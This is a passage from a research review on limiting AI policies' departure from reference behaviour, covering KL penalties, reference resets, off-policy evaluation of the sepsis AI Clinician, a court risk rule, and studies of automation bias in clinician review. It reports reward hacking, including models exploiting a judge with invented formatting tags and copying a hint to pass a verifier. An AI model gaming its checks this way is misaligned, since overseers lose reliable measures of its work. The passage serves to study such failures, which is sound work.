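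Training without the penalty reached 95% on a broader test of following instructions, against 81% with the lighter penalty. But its images scored far below the original model's (6.73 against 9.70) on a separate model of human preferences that was not used in training. The penalised model's images scored slightly above the original's (10.17). The variety of the images also fell by more than a quarter without the penalty.

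Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, accept that a KL penalty can work when the reference is good enough, and study what to do when it is weak. They use the weak reference as a comparison instead of a constraint. They train a policy on the proxy, have people choose between its behaviour and the reference's, learn a correction to add to the proxy, and train again. The correction is meant to leave the proxy's scores alone where it already ranks a pair correctly. Where the proxy is wrong, the method favours lowering the score of the worse behaviour over raising the other.

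On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, repairing the proxy reward matched or beat the alternatives, including learning a reward from scratch, and needed substantially fewer human choices. A statistical model of human judgement simulated these choices, so the experiments don't test whether real people would notice the bad behaviour. Repairing the proxy also doesn't limit how far the final policy departs from reference behaviour.

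### Close to the reference and still wrong

Many developers now train language models on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests. A check can accept a wrong answer. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) call this a hack and examine what a limit can do about it.

A KL penalty limits how much hacking can increase. If the trained model diverges from the reference by K nats, the share of its answers that are hacks can differ from the reference's by at most √(K/2). Suppose the check accepts 60% of the reference's answers and the penalty has a weight of 20. Under ideal training, K can't exceed 0.4/20 = 0.02 nats, so the share of hacks can change by at most 10 percentage points. If the reference hacks 5% of the time, the trained model does so at most 15% of the time. At 2 nats the bound is 100 points, so the budgets of 10 and 20 nats that Cohen and colleagues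 used would guarantee nothing here.

The bound gives the size of the change but not its direction. Suppose the check accepts two types of answer, X and Y, and only one type is correct. Because the check rewards both equally, the training record is the same whichever type is correct. An adjustment that makes only X rarer removes hacks if Y is correct, but removes correct answers if X is correct. Moya and colleagues prove from this that no method using only the training record can guarantee fewer hacks without losing correct answers. This covers a KL penalty, because the penalty depends only on the model and its reference. Pulling a policy back towards the reference can even do harm if the policy has become more accurate than the reference.

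They then trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence according to rules. The check looked only at the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint with those two digits right and the rest wrong. After 20 rounds, the check accepted 99.4% of the model's answers, but only 2.2% were correct. When the researchers also revealed whether each accepted answer was correct, and trained against the hacks this exposed, 97.2% of answers were correct. Auditing only a random quarter of the accepted answers gave 95.2%.

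This is encouraging for human review, since reviewers could supply such audits during training. But the task was easy to audit. The main way to cheat was to copy the hint, so catching a few hacks could teach the model to avoid the rest. The audits were also always right.

### Loosening or replacing the limit

He and colleagues loosen the limit by applying it only to suspicious outputs. They compare how the proxy ranks an image with how two other scoring models rank it, and penalise only the images that the proxy favours far more than the others do. These are about 10% of the total. In effect, this is a trigger that sends an output to a stricter training rule instead of a person. One task was to draw legible text:

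| Training | Legible text (the proxy) | Human-preference model | Variety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No limit | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| Limit on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| Limit on suspicious images | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

The selective limit kept nearly all the gain in the proxy and lost no quality on this measure. This was partly due to another part of the method, a bonus for images unlike the others. Without the bonus, the preference score was 9.22 and variety was 19.9, both below the original model's. He and colleagues also report other quality scores, but two of these come from the models that select the suspicious images, so they are not independent evidence.

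Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, replace the limit with a penalty on the size of the training gradient. They argue that reward hacks often sit on sharp peaks of the proxy reward, where a small change to an answer greatly changes its score. The penalty steers the model towards flatter regions and lets it move any distance from the reference.

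They trained models on school maths problems, with either a fixed rule or a small language model judging the answers. These are the shares of test problems answered correctly:

| Model and judge | Before training | No limit | KL penalty | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger model, language-model judge | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| Smaller model, language-model judge | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
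| Larger model, fixed rule | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| Smaller model, fixed rule | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |

Without a limit, the smaller model learned to exploit the language-model judge by adding extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The KL penalty helped when that judge did the scoring. With the fixed rule, the penalty made no difference to the larger model and lowered the smaller model's result by 8 points. A limit on departure is most useful when the scoring method is easy to exploit. Some developers have dropped the KL penalty when training on fixed rules.

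The gradient penalty did better in all four cases, but it doesn't restrict how far the model has moved, so a review trigger would need its own measure of distance. Ackermann and colleagues also acknowledge that the penalty could favour a flat region where the proxy is consistently wrong. Moya and colleagues give the extreme case, a check that accepts every answer. The gradient is then zero and the penalty does nothing, however many answers are wrong.

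### A reference that moves

Another way to loosen a limit is to periodically replace the reference with the current policy, which researchers call a *reference reset*. Each new version stays close to the last one, but the distance from the original reference can grow without any single step breaking the limit.

Departures from the reference add up when training with a KL penalty is repeated and each round's result becomes the new reference. Under the best policy, a second round multiplies each action's probability by e^(R/λ) again, where R is the action's reward and λ is the penalty weight. Ackermann and colleagues derive the general rule that i rounds with a given penalty weight have the same best policy as one round with that weight divided by i.

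Take the fentanyl example again, with only the two higher doses, proxy scores of 0.8 and 1.0, and a λ of 0.1. With a reset after every round, the policy changes like this:

| Rounds | Share given 5 μg/kg/h | KL from the previous version | KL from the doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5% | | |
| 1 | 16% | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 58% | 0.46 | 1.48 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.27 | 3.07 |
| 4 | 99% | 0.05 | 3.57 |

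Each round moves the policy by less than half a nat, and the last round looks the safest. Yet by that round almost every baby gets a dose that the doctors gave to one in 40. The departure that a cap on the likelihood ratio allows compounds over successive versions, as it does over the steps of a plan.

In experiments, resets have so far helped more than they have hurt. Ackermann and colleagues trained four language models to summarise Reddit posts, using a large reward model's scores as the true measure of quality. Resets raised the share of summaries that scored higher than a reference summary from 62% to 78%, from 69% to 76% and from 54% to 70% in three of the models, and made almost no difference in the fourth. On a broader set of instructions, resets did about as well as a fixed reference for two models and slightly worse for a third.

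Ackermann and colleagues tried a range of fixed penalty weights for one model, and none did as well as the resets, which suggests that resets do more than weaken the penalty. They found that the training gradient jumps after each reset and then settles, and that the proxy becomes more accurate as it settles. The benefit therefore seems to come from the path the training takes. These runs don't show that drift is harmless, because the researchers could watch the true reward throughout.

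He et al. reset the reference whenever the KL divergence passes a threshold, or after a set number of steps. A hospital might call a reviewer when the divergence passes the threshold, but in this method the reset removes the warning. When they continued the text-drawing run from 600 steps to 1,400, legibility rose from 0.92 to 0.96 while the human-preference score fell from 9.75 to 9.51, just below the original model's. The decline is small, and longer training might have caused it even with a fixed reference.

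A reference can also change without anyone deciding that it should. If a hospital recalculates its usual dose range every year from recent records, and those records include doses the system recommended, the system is judged partly against its own past recommendations. Measuring against the original reference as well would reveal this. In the fentanyl table, a review trigger set at 1 nat from the doctors goes off in the second round, but the same trigger measured from the previous version never does.

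## Studies of recorded medical and court decisions

The researchers who ran these training experiments could measure the true reward, but a hospital or court usually has only records of what people decided and what happened next. *Off-policy evaluation* uses such records to estimate how well a policy would have done if someone had followed it.

### How records score an untried policy

Off-policy evaluation reweights records the same way conformal policy control does. If doctors gave a high dose to 5 of 100 similar patients and a new policy would always give it, the evaluation uses only those 5 records and counts each one 20 times.

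When treatment involves many decisions, the weights multiply, and a record is full evidence about the new policy only if the doctors did what the policy would have done at every step. If the policy departs from usual practice five times, each time choosing an action that doctors took in 5% of such cases, about 3 records in 10 million match it. Even if doctors make the policy's choice 80% of the time at each of 13 decisions, only about 5% of complete records match.

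The method therefore needs *overlap*: the people in the records must have had some chance of taking every action the new policy might take in the same situation. Where they had none, the records contain no examples to reweight. The *effective sample size* is roughly the number of equally weighted records that would give an equally precise estimate. Statisticians usually calculate it as the square of the sum of the weights, divided by the sum of the squared weights. If 99 records have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, the effective sample size is about 4.

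Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings*, trained a policy on records of intensive care patients with sepsis and tested it on the records of 3,855 others. On average, only 25 of the test patients had received exactly the treatment that the policy recommended. These patients' stays averaged 3.7 four-hour periods, compared with 13 for all patients, because a short stay offers fewer chances for the treatment to differ from the policy. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action, which is as close to usual practice as a fixed rule can be, matched only 167 patients.

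The estimate is therefore most reliable for policies that stay close to the recorded decisions. A hospital that wants to know whether a large departure is safe will find few relevant records, and those will come from unusual patients.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known attempt to learn better treatment from records is the AI Clinician, which Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018) describe in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. It recommends doses of intravenous fluids and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for patients with sepsis.

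The team built the system from 17,083 intensive care admissions at a Boston teaching hospital and tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other US hospitals. They divided each patient's record into four-hour periods, sorted the patient's condition in each period into one of 750 states, and grouped the doses into 25 combinations. The system earned 100 points if a patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died. It also had a simple deviation limit, because the team dropped any transition between states that appeared fewer than five times under a given treatment. This left the system to choose only among treatments that doctors used fairly often.

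The AI Clinician recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave. Patients in the 128 hospitals were on vasopressors 17% of the time and would have been on them 30% of the time under the system's advice. Off-policy evaluation scored the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and the system's at 84.5.

Gottesman and colleagues give a formula for converting such scores to death rates. Assuming stays of 14 periods, the average in the Boston data, the doctors' score corresponds to a death rate of about 17%, close to the actual rate of 16.4% in these hospitals. The system's score corresponds to less than 2%. Better doses of two treatments are unlikely to save nine out of ten of the patients who now die.

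The team also argued for the system by comparing its recommendations with the doses doctors gave. Vasopressor doses were very close to the recommendations 58% of the time, and fluid doses 36% of the time. Mortality was lowest among patients whose doses matched, and it rose as doses moved further from the recommendation in either direction.

### Why agreement can look like success

Lower mortality where doctors and the system agree doesn't show that the system is right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that doctors give no vasopressor to mildly ill patients, of whom 5% die, and a high dose to severely ill patients, of whom 50% die. Without the drug, 80% of the severely ill patients would die. A system that never recommends the drug agrees with the doctors only on the mildly ill patients, so mortality is 5% where they agree and 50% where they don't. Yet following the system would kill another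 30 of every 100 severely ill patients.

Gottesman and colleagues, who included three of the AI Clinician's creators, found this pattern in the Boston records five months before the AI Clinician paper appeared. Mortality was lowest where doctors' doses matched those of a learned policy, but it was also lowest where they matched a policy of random doses or one of no treatment. For vasopressors, the graphs for the three policies were indistinguishable. Most recorded doses were small, so most of the doses each policy recommended were close to zero on the scale of the graph. All three graphs therefore mainly showed that sicker patients got more of the drug and died more often.

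The same confusion can affect what a system learns. The policies that Gottesman and colleagues trained tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors nearly always treat these patients aggressively, and many die anyway. Because the records contained almost no such patients who went untreated, the algorithm estimated that a rarely used approach might work better.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, applied similar objections to the AI Clinician. They pointed out that a policy of giving no drugs usually scored higher than the doctors in the original paper's results. They also argued that the evaluation lets a system avoid penalties for hard cases. If doctors treat a very sick patient well and the patient dies, the death lowers the doctors' score, but it barely affects the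 system's score if the system would have chosen a different treatment.

Jeter and colleagues also objected to the four-hour periods. Within one period, a patient's blood pressure can collapse and then recover because a doctor gave a vasopressor. The average for that period may look normal, so the system could learn to give vasopressors to patients with normal blood pressure. The results also differed between the two sets of records. Giving 1.2 litres less fluid than the system recommended was associated with nearly double the mortality in Boston, but with no difference in mortality in the other hospitals.

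Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They agreed that the no-drug score was misleading, because it came only from the healthiest patients, but denied that their system's score had the same fault. They argued that a system that benefited from this bias would mostly recommend no treatment, whereas theirs recommended more vasopressor than the doctors gave. They also rejected Jeter and colleagues' reconstruction of the system, which withheld treatment from a patient with low blood pressure. They objected that the reconstruction used a different model and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both treatments, and that the example was a single patient.

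The reply is convincing about the reconstruction but less so about the score. A policy can score higher because hard cases are left out, even if it doesn't recommend no treatment. It only has to differ from the doctors more often in patients who are likely to die. The evaluation did give every record some weight, because it assumed that the system takes its recommended action 99% of the time and one of the others 1% of the time. But if that 1% is spread evenly over the other 24 actions, a single disagreement makes a record count about 1/2,400 as much as agreement would, if doctors choose the two actions equally often.

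Komorowski and colleagues also reported that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5% of the time. In the other 237 states, nearly a third, they had chosen it 5% of the time or less. These rarer treatments still satisfied the system's own limit, but several such choices in a row would leave almost no matching records.

They conceded two points that weaken the original argument. The first was that little can be inferred about cases where the system and the doctors differ, which are the only cases where the system would change treatment. The second was that the comparison of doses used each patient's average, so a patient who got a litre too much fluid and later a litre too little counted as a perfect match. They said the system was nowhere near ready for clinical use and needed testing in trials.

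Other researchers have continued to use agreement with doctors as evidence. *Learning Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports that mortality was mostly lower where doctors' treatment differed little from its model's. In *Learning dynamic treatment strategies for coronary heart diseases by artificial intelligence*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2022) found that their system's choices were very similar to the doctors' for patients who survived, and much less similar for those who died. The system was trained partly to imitate doctors, which limits its departures from their choices. The difference between the two groups could again reflect how sick the patients were. Researchers also still use off-policy scores. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026) compares the estimated value of AI-recommended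 sepsis treatments with that of doctors' choices on held-out records.

### When usual practice is hazardous

Instead of estimating survival, researchers can check a system's recommendations against a list of decisions that experts consider dangerous. Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, did this for the AI Clinician. The group included several of its creators. They used expert opinion and the medical literature to define four hazardous decisions, and counted how often doctors had made them in the Boston records:

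| Patient's condition | Hazardous decision | Times the condition arose | Share in which doctors made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very low blood pressure (below 55 mmHg) | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 29,089 | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure (above 95 mmHg) | Maximum vasopressor dose | 118,869 | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and low pressure in the central veins | No fluid | 661 | 54% |
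| Normal blood pressure but signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid dose | 9,409 | 37.4% |

The blood pressures are averages over the heartbeat, and the usual target in sepsis is at least 65 mmHg. Doctors made one of the four decisions at 21,489 of 984,269 data points, or 2.2%. The original AI Clinician recommended one at 20,079 data points, about 7% fewer. Festor and colleagues then retrained the system with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision. The retrained system recommended one at 18,929 data points, 12% fewer than the doctors.

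This test needs no estimate of what would have happened to the patients, so the lack of matching records doesn't affect it. But the improvement is modest. The retrained system still recommended seven hazardous decisions for every eight the doctors made, because a penalty lowers a decision's score without ruling it out. A hard limit that checked blood pressure and dose before each recommendation could have blocked all of them, but it would also have blocked any that were right for a particular patient.

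Festor and colleagues also concluded that the penalty reduced performance only slightly, based on off-policy scores of 99.5 for the original system, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for the doctors. If they used the original scale, a score of 0 would mean that about half of the doctors' patients died, but only 18.9% of patients in the Boston data used to build the original system died within 90 days. These scores are therefore weak evidence that the penalty did no harm.

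The figures for doctors show that reference behaviour can be unsafe. If doctors leave 53.7% of patients with very low blood pressure untreated, a system that left all of them untreated would do so 1.9 times as often as the doctors. A cap of 2 on the likelihood ratio would allow this, and the KL divergence would be only 0.6 nats. Only a limit based on what is known to cause harm, like the hard limits on infusion pumps, would block it.

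The 53.7% is not an error rate because, as Festor and colleagues warn, doctors probably made some of these decisions deliberately, for reasons missing from the records. The researchers tried to exclude patients whose treatment was being withdrawn, but some patients near the end of life probably remained. Untreated patients also tended to have less organ failure, so doctors may have tolerated low blood pressure in people who were otherwise fairly well. A patient with bleeding around the brain may need unusually high blood pressure. There is also no agreed threshold for low blood pressure, and the study didn't examine patients' outcomes after each kind of decision.

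Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, give further examples of missing context in discussing the AI Clinician. Electronic records don't capture some of the fluid a patient loses, so the system may recommend more fluid when a doctor can see that the patient already has too much. A doctor may ignore a strange blood test result that probably came from a faulty sample. Because the system uses only the patient's current state, it may also recommend a sudden change of dose that doctors would avoid.

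A system could leave low blood pressure untreated as often as doctors do but in the wrong patients, as with the babies whose opioid tolerance a system couldn't detect. A doctor at the bedside could notice the mistake, but experiments that show doctors unsafe dose recommendations from an AI are needed to measure how often this happens.

### Advising only where doctors differ

One response is to let a system depart from usual practice only where the records can test the departure. Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) advise in *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* that such records will be more reliable for refining existing practice than for discovering new treatments.

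*An interpretable RL framework for pre-deployment modeling in ICU hypotension management* (2022) describes a system for treating low blood pressure that gives advice only where doctors appear to have used several reasonable treatments for similar patients. Its effective sample size was between 705 and 785, depending on how the researchers defined the reward, compared with 1,000 for current practice. Other recent attempts with the same data had effective sample sizes of a few hundred or fewer.

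Such a system misses any improvement that would require something doctors rarely do. Missing context can also bias its results, since two doctors may have chosen different treatments because their patients differed in a way that nobody recorded. A larger effective sample makes the estimate more stable but can't correct that bias.

### A court rule with no overlap

There is no overlap when the reference is a fixed rule. In Dane County, Wisconsin, judges receive a recommendation from a scoring tool when deciding whether to release arrested people before trial. The tool adds points for factors such as a current violent offence or an earlier conviction, and flags anyone with 4 or more points as at raised risk of committing a new violent crime. Nobody with 3 points is flagged and everyone with 5 is, so reweighting cannot estimate the effect of moving the threshold.

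Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Policy Learning through Extrapolation*, assume a limit on how quickly the tool's effect can change from one score to the next, and calculate the range of effects that fits both the data and the assumption. Their method then chooses the rule that does best in the worst case within that range. The existing rule is always an option, and its results are known from the records, so the method keeps it unless a change looks better even in the worst case.

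Suppose, with invented numbers, that people with 3 points commit 1 more violent crime per 100 people when the judge sees that they have no flag than when the judge sees no score. If this effect can change by at most 2 per 100 for each extra point, it is at most 5 more crimes per 100 for people with 5 points. Suppose also that showing the flag prevents no crimes compared with showing no score. Removing the flag from people with 5 points then leads to at most 5 more crimes per 100. If one crime is as bad as 10 flags, the worst-case harm from removing a flag is half the harm of the flag, so the method removes it. If one crime is as bad as 30 flags, the worst-case harm is one and a half times that of the flag, so the method keeps it.

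Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to 1,891 cases from an experiment that randomised whether the judge saw the tool's output. For people without a flag, the estimated effect changed little from score to score, so the data limited what might happen if the county removed flags. For people with a flag, the effect jumped between 5 and 6 points, and the data essentially did not limit what might happen if the county flagged more people. The method could therefore support relaxing the rule but not tightening it.

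The result depended on how bad the researchers assumed a violent crime to be compared with a flag. If they assumed it was between 1 and 11 times as bad, the method raised the threshold from 4 points to 6, the highest score in the data, which removed 95% of the flags. Above 11, the threshold stayed at 4. This means that in the method's worst case, there was roughly one extra violent crime for every 11 flags removed. When the researchers changed the points given for each factor instead of the threshold, the method returned to the existing rule once they assumed a crime was at least five times as bad as a flag.

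These results depend on assumptions that the data can't confirm. Ben-Michael and colleagues limited the change between scores to three times the largest difference they had seen between neighbouring scores, and say that other choices are possible. They also used an 80% confidence level, which leaves up to a one in five chance that the guarantee fails because of random variation in the data. The main result changed little when they varied both choices, but the guarantee still depends on the true effects lying within the assumed range.

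The 95% reduction in flags may also matter less than it appears, because a flag only advises the judge, who makes the decision. When the researchers penalised the judge's decision to require cash bail instead of the flag, the method could not identify any change as safe. The tool had only small effects on judges and defendants, so the uncertainty was larger than any likely gain. The method also kept the existing table that recommends for or against cash bail.

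Keeping the existing rule here means only that the records couldn't justify a change. The guarantee compares a new rule with the old one, so it doesn't protect a county whose old rule flags too many people. Randomising the recommendation itself in borderline cases, as well as whether the judge sees it, would create the missing overlap, where similar cases receive different recommendations.

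## Experiments on human reviewers

A review trigger, like the Dane County flag, leaves the decision to a person. It helps only if that person can tell a harmful departure from a good one. Records are rarely enough to judge this ability, because nobody knows what the same person would have decided without the system's advice. In an experiment, researchers can include advice they know is wrong and count how often people follow it.

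### Unsafe doses at a simulated bedside

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, put 38 intensive care physicians in a simulated ward with a mannequin, a monitor, a paper chart and a researcher playing the nurse. Each physician saw six patients with sepsis. For each patient, the physicians chose doses of fluid and vasopressor, saw an AI recommendation, and chose again. They then said whether they would stop the recommended doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

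The team included Komorowski, first author of the AI Clinician paper, but the researchers wrote the recommendations themselves. In 76 of the 228 trials they recommended far too much or too little of one or both drugs.

| | Unsafe advice (76 trials) | Safe advice (152 trials) |
|---|---|---|
| Physician stopped it | 83% | 29% |
| Physician asked for senior help | 57% | 36% |
| Physician did either | 92% | at least 36% |

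In their abstract, Festor and colleagues compare 92% for unsafe advice with 29% for safe advice, but only the 92% includes physicians who asked a senior colleague for help. The matching figure for safe advice must be at least 36%, since physicians asked for help in that share of the safe trials. They had asked for help in 40% of all trials before seeing any advice, so some of the extra 9 points probably came from physicians who already wanted a second opinion. Counting a request for help as a success assumes that the senior colleague would reject the dose, but the senior physicians in the experiment stopped 83% of unsafe doses themselves.

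Stopping 29% of safe doses produces many false alarms when most advice is safe. Reviewers with these rates would stop about 660 harmful outputs and 14,500 harmless ones from the queue of 50,750 in the first section's example.

Half of the physicians also provided usable data from eye-tracking glasses. They looked at the AI screen more after unsafe advice (960 fixations on average) than after safe advice (700). But they paid no extra attention to the explanations on that screen, and they didn't look back at the chart or the monitor more often, perhaps because they had just examined the patient. Still, these results suggest that they compared the advice with the dose they had already chosen and did not investigate why the two differed. A reviewer who does this is in effect applying a second deviation limit, with their own habits as the reference.

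The study design probably made the physicians look better at catching unsafe advice than they would be on a real ward. Festor and colleagues chose unsafe doses that most clinicians would find inappropriate, and acknowledge that this may overstate how often doctors would stop unsafe advice. The physicians were under no time pressure. A third of the advice was unsafe, and the researchers had told the physicians that nobody had yet tested the system prospectively, so they had more reason to expect a dangerous recommendation than a doctor who has seen months of sensible ones.

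In one unsafe trial per physician, the nurse also argued up to three times against the physician's decision, to test their resolve. Two of the 38 physicians, both junior, changed their minds and let the unsafe dose through.

### When better advice looks wrong

A system meant to improve on standard care must sometimes recommend treatment that doctors trained in that care would not give. Festor and colleagues call this a "mysterious oracle dilemma". The system's advice is better on average but sometimes worse, and its users may get no explanation to help them tell which advice is worse. If the AI Clinician was right to recommend more vasopressor than doctors gave, some of its best advice would have looked like overdosing.

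The simulated ward couldn't test this because it contained no dose that looked wrong but was known to be better. Nobody could have written one with confidence, since the best doses for sepsis are unknown. Image diagnosis is easier to study because researchers can know the right answer.

Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 223 dermatologists to classify 24 skin lesions as benign or malignant, before and after seeing AI advice. The advice was wrong for 5 of the 24, and the dermatologists knew that it was about 80% accurate. These are the cases in which the advice could have changed a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse:

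| First answer | AI advice | Cases | Switched to the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Right | 1,384 | 10% |
| Right | Wrong | 569 | 14% |

The dermatologists rarely gave way to the AI's advice, and did so slightly more often when it was wrong than when it was right. Their accuracy rose by about one percentage point, to 65%, although copying the AI would have scored 79%. The scoring may understate how much the advice influenced them, because they answered on a scale from 0 to 100 and an answer near the middle counted as wrong. Someone could therefore move a long way towards the right answer without getting credit.

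Clinicians in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* were much more willing to change their minds. When the AI disagreed with their first diagnosis, they accepted its answer in 395 of 499 cases, and 96% of those final diagnoses were right. In the 104 cases where they rejected its answer, only 32% of final diagnoses were right. Professors rejected the AI's answer about a third of the time, more often than residents did, but were right in only 11 of those 26 cases.

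The 2026 review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* reports that experts are less likely to follow wrong advice. But *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (2026) cites evidence that experienced radiologists are also more likely to ignore correct advice, especially when it contradicts their first diagnosis. A hospital that assigns review to its most senior doctors may therefore catch more bad departures but also reject more good ones.

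People also reject good advice outside medicine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy with the general public, and both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they followed incorrect advice.

### Automation bias

People who resist good advice can still follow bad advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines *automation bias* as the tendency to rely too much on automated outputs while discounting information that contradicts them. Researchers first described it in aviation. It can lead to errors of commission, in which someone acts on a wrong output, or errors of omission, in which someone misses a problem because the system raised no alarm.

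A randomised trial from the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, tested 44 physicians in Pakistan for errors of commission. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For 22 of them, the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. About 70% of each group consulted the advice, according to NEJM Clinician.

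The physicians with error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with flawed advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. The flawed advice contained errors in only half the cases, so if the whole loss came from those cases, the physicians scored about 28 points lower on them. The trial had no group without AI, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from the lack of correct advice and how much from mistakes that the flawed advice caused.

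Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026), in *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, used a design that could separate automation bias from mistakes doctors would have made anyway. Thirteen family doctors in Spain held 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients. An AI assistant ran during every consultation, but the researchers randomised whether the doctor could see its suggestions. When the assistant's suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first diagnosis matched it in 55.8% of consultations where the suggestion was visible and 38.8% where it was hidden. Counting every match as automation bias would have more than tripled the estimate, because doctors often made the same mistake without seeing the suggestion. The 17-point difference between the groups could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

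The assistant still did more good than harm in that study. Doctors included the right diagnosis in their top three in 75% of consultations, up from 62%. However, they had none of the other diagnostic aids they would normally have, and at least one author is affiliated with the company that makes the assistant.

Less obvious errors get past more people than extreme doses do. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), 59 nurses and 9 physicians each reviewed 21 short cases, 11 of which had wrong AI recommendations. They accepted 50% of the wrong recommendations and rejected 16% of the right ones. They had ample warning that the AI was unreliable, because they learned after every case whether it had been right. They also reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, by about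 0.8 points on a seven-point scale, so many reviewers seem to need more than a vague doubt before they reject a recommendation.

The nurses were judging diagnoses, which is not usually their job, and the researchers recruited participants from a paid survey panel without checking their licences, so the 50% figure is a poor estimate for doctors. But wrong advice was more common than right advice, which should have made the participants warier.

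In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), tutors and lay participants made decisions about tutoring, some with AI suggestions and some without. When the AI's suggestion was wrong, 66% of the tutors' decisions were wrong, compared with 76% of the lay participants'. Both groups did better on the same questions without suggestions.

Time pressure, which the simulated ward lacked, seems to make the errors larger. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and two weeks later with AI estimates. Wrong AI advice overturned a correct first estimate about 7% of the time. This happened no more often under a time limit, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth. The AI's estimates influenced the experts' final estimates almost as much as their own first estimates did, and this influence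 grew when time was short.

### When the system raises no alarm

Errors of omission matter for review triggers because most outputs never trigger a review. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) studied these errors in ten NHS breast screening readers with a median of 14 years' experience. The readers assessed 60 mammograms without AI, then again six weeks later with a commercial system that marks suspicious areas. The researchers deliberately included many cases that the system got wrong.

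For the 14 cancers that the system had missed, the median reader's detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Readers also moved their eyes to new points slightly less often on these images when they had AI. For the 14 healthy cases that the system had wrongly marked, the median share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. Readers seem to have dismissed many false alarms but treated the absence of an alarm as reassurance.

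If this holds for other kinds of review, a trigger that misses a harmful output has two bad effects. No reviewer receives the output, and anyone who sees it later may check it less carefully because it has no flag. The earlier calculation, in which 200 harmful outputs went unflagged, included only the first effect.

Lowering the threshold would produce fewer missed cases but more marks to read. The median reading time was 34 seconds when the system had marked four or more areas and 25 seconds when it had marked none, according to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*. The researchers recommend that developers reduce missed cancers without adding marks. The study had only ten readers, and all of them read without AI first, so the order of the rounds could have affected the results. But the errors came from a real product, whereas most of these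 experiments used invented ones.

### Explanations, warnings and effort

Explanations may help reviewers catch an AI's errors. In a study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms with AI ratings. The researchers had shifted 30% of the ratings by one category. Human-AI Coevolution's *Evaluating cognitive biases in AI-assisted mammography interpretation* reports that the ratings swayed the radiologists in 36.1% of the shifted cases, and that heat maps showing what had influenced the AI roughly halved that rate. But the radiologists always saw the heat maps in their third reading of the same images, so practice could account for part of the improvement.

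Explanations can also make an error more convincing. In an earlier X-ray study reported by Euronews (2024), when the relevant part of the image was highlighted, readers were accurate 92.8% of the time if the AI was right and 23.6% of the time if it was wrong. When readers saw similar past cases instead, the figures were 85.3% and 26.1%. Highlighting helped considerably when the AI was right but did not protect readers from its errors.

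Warning reviewers about the particular case looks more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained planted errors in three of them. The design was partly the same as in the Pakistani trial, but here everyone received the flawed advice. One group also saw ChatGPT's average accuracy on a benchmark, and a score and traffic light for each case based on ratings by three other language models. That group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

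The traffic light triggers review by comparing models, so the physician doesn't have to notice a problem first. However, the trial can't separate the light's effect from that of the benchmark figure, and the planted errors may have been unusually easy for the other models to catch. If all three models missed an error, as models with similar training can, the light would reassure the physician about bad advice.

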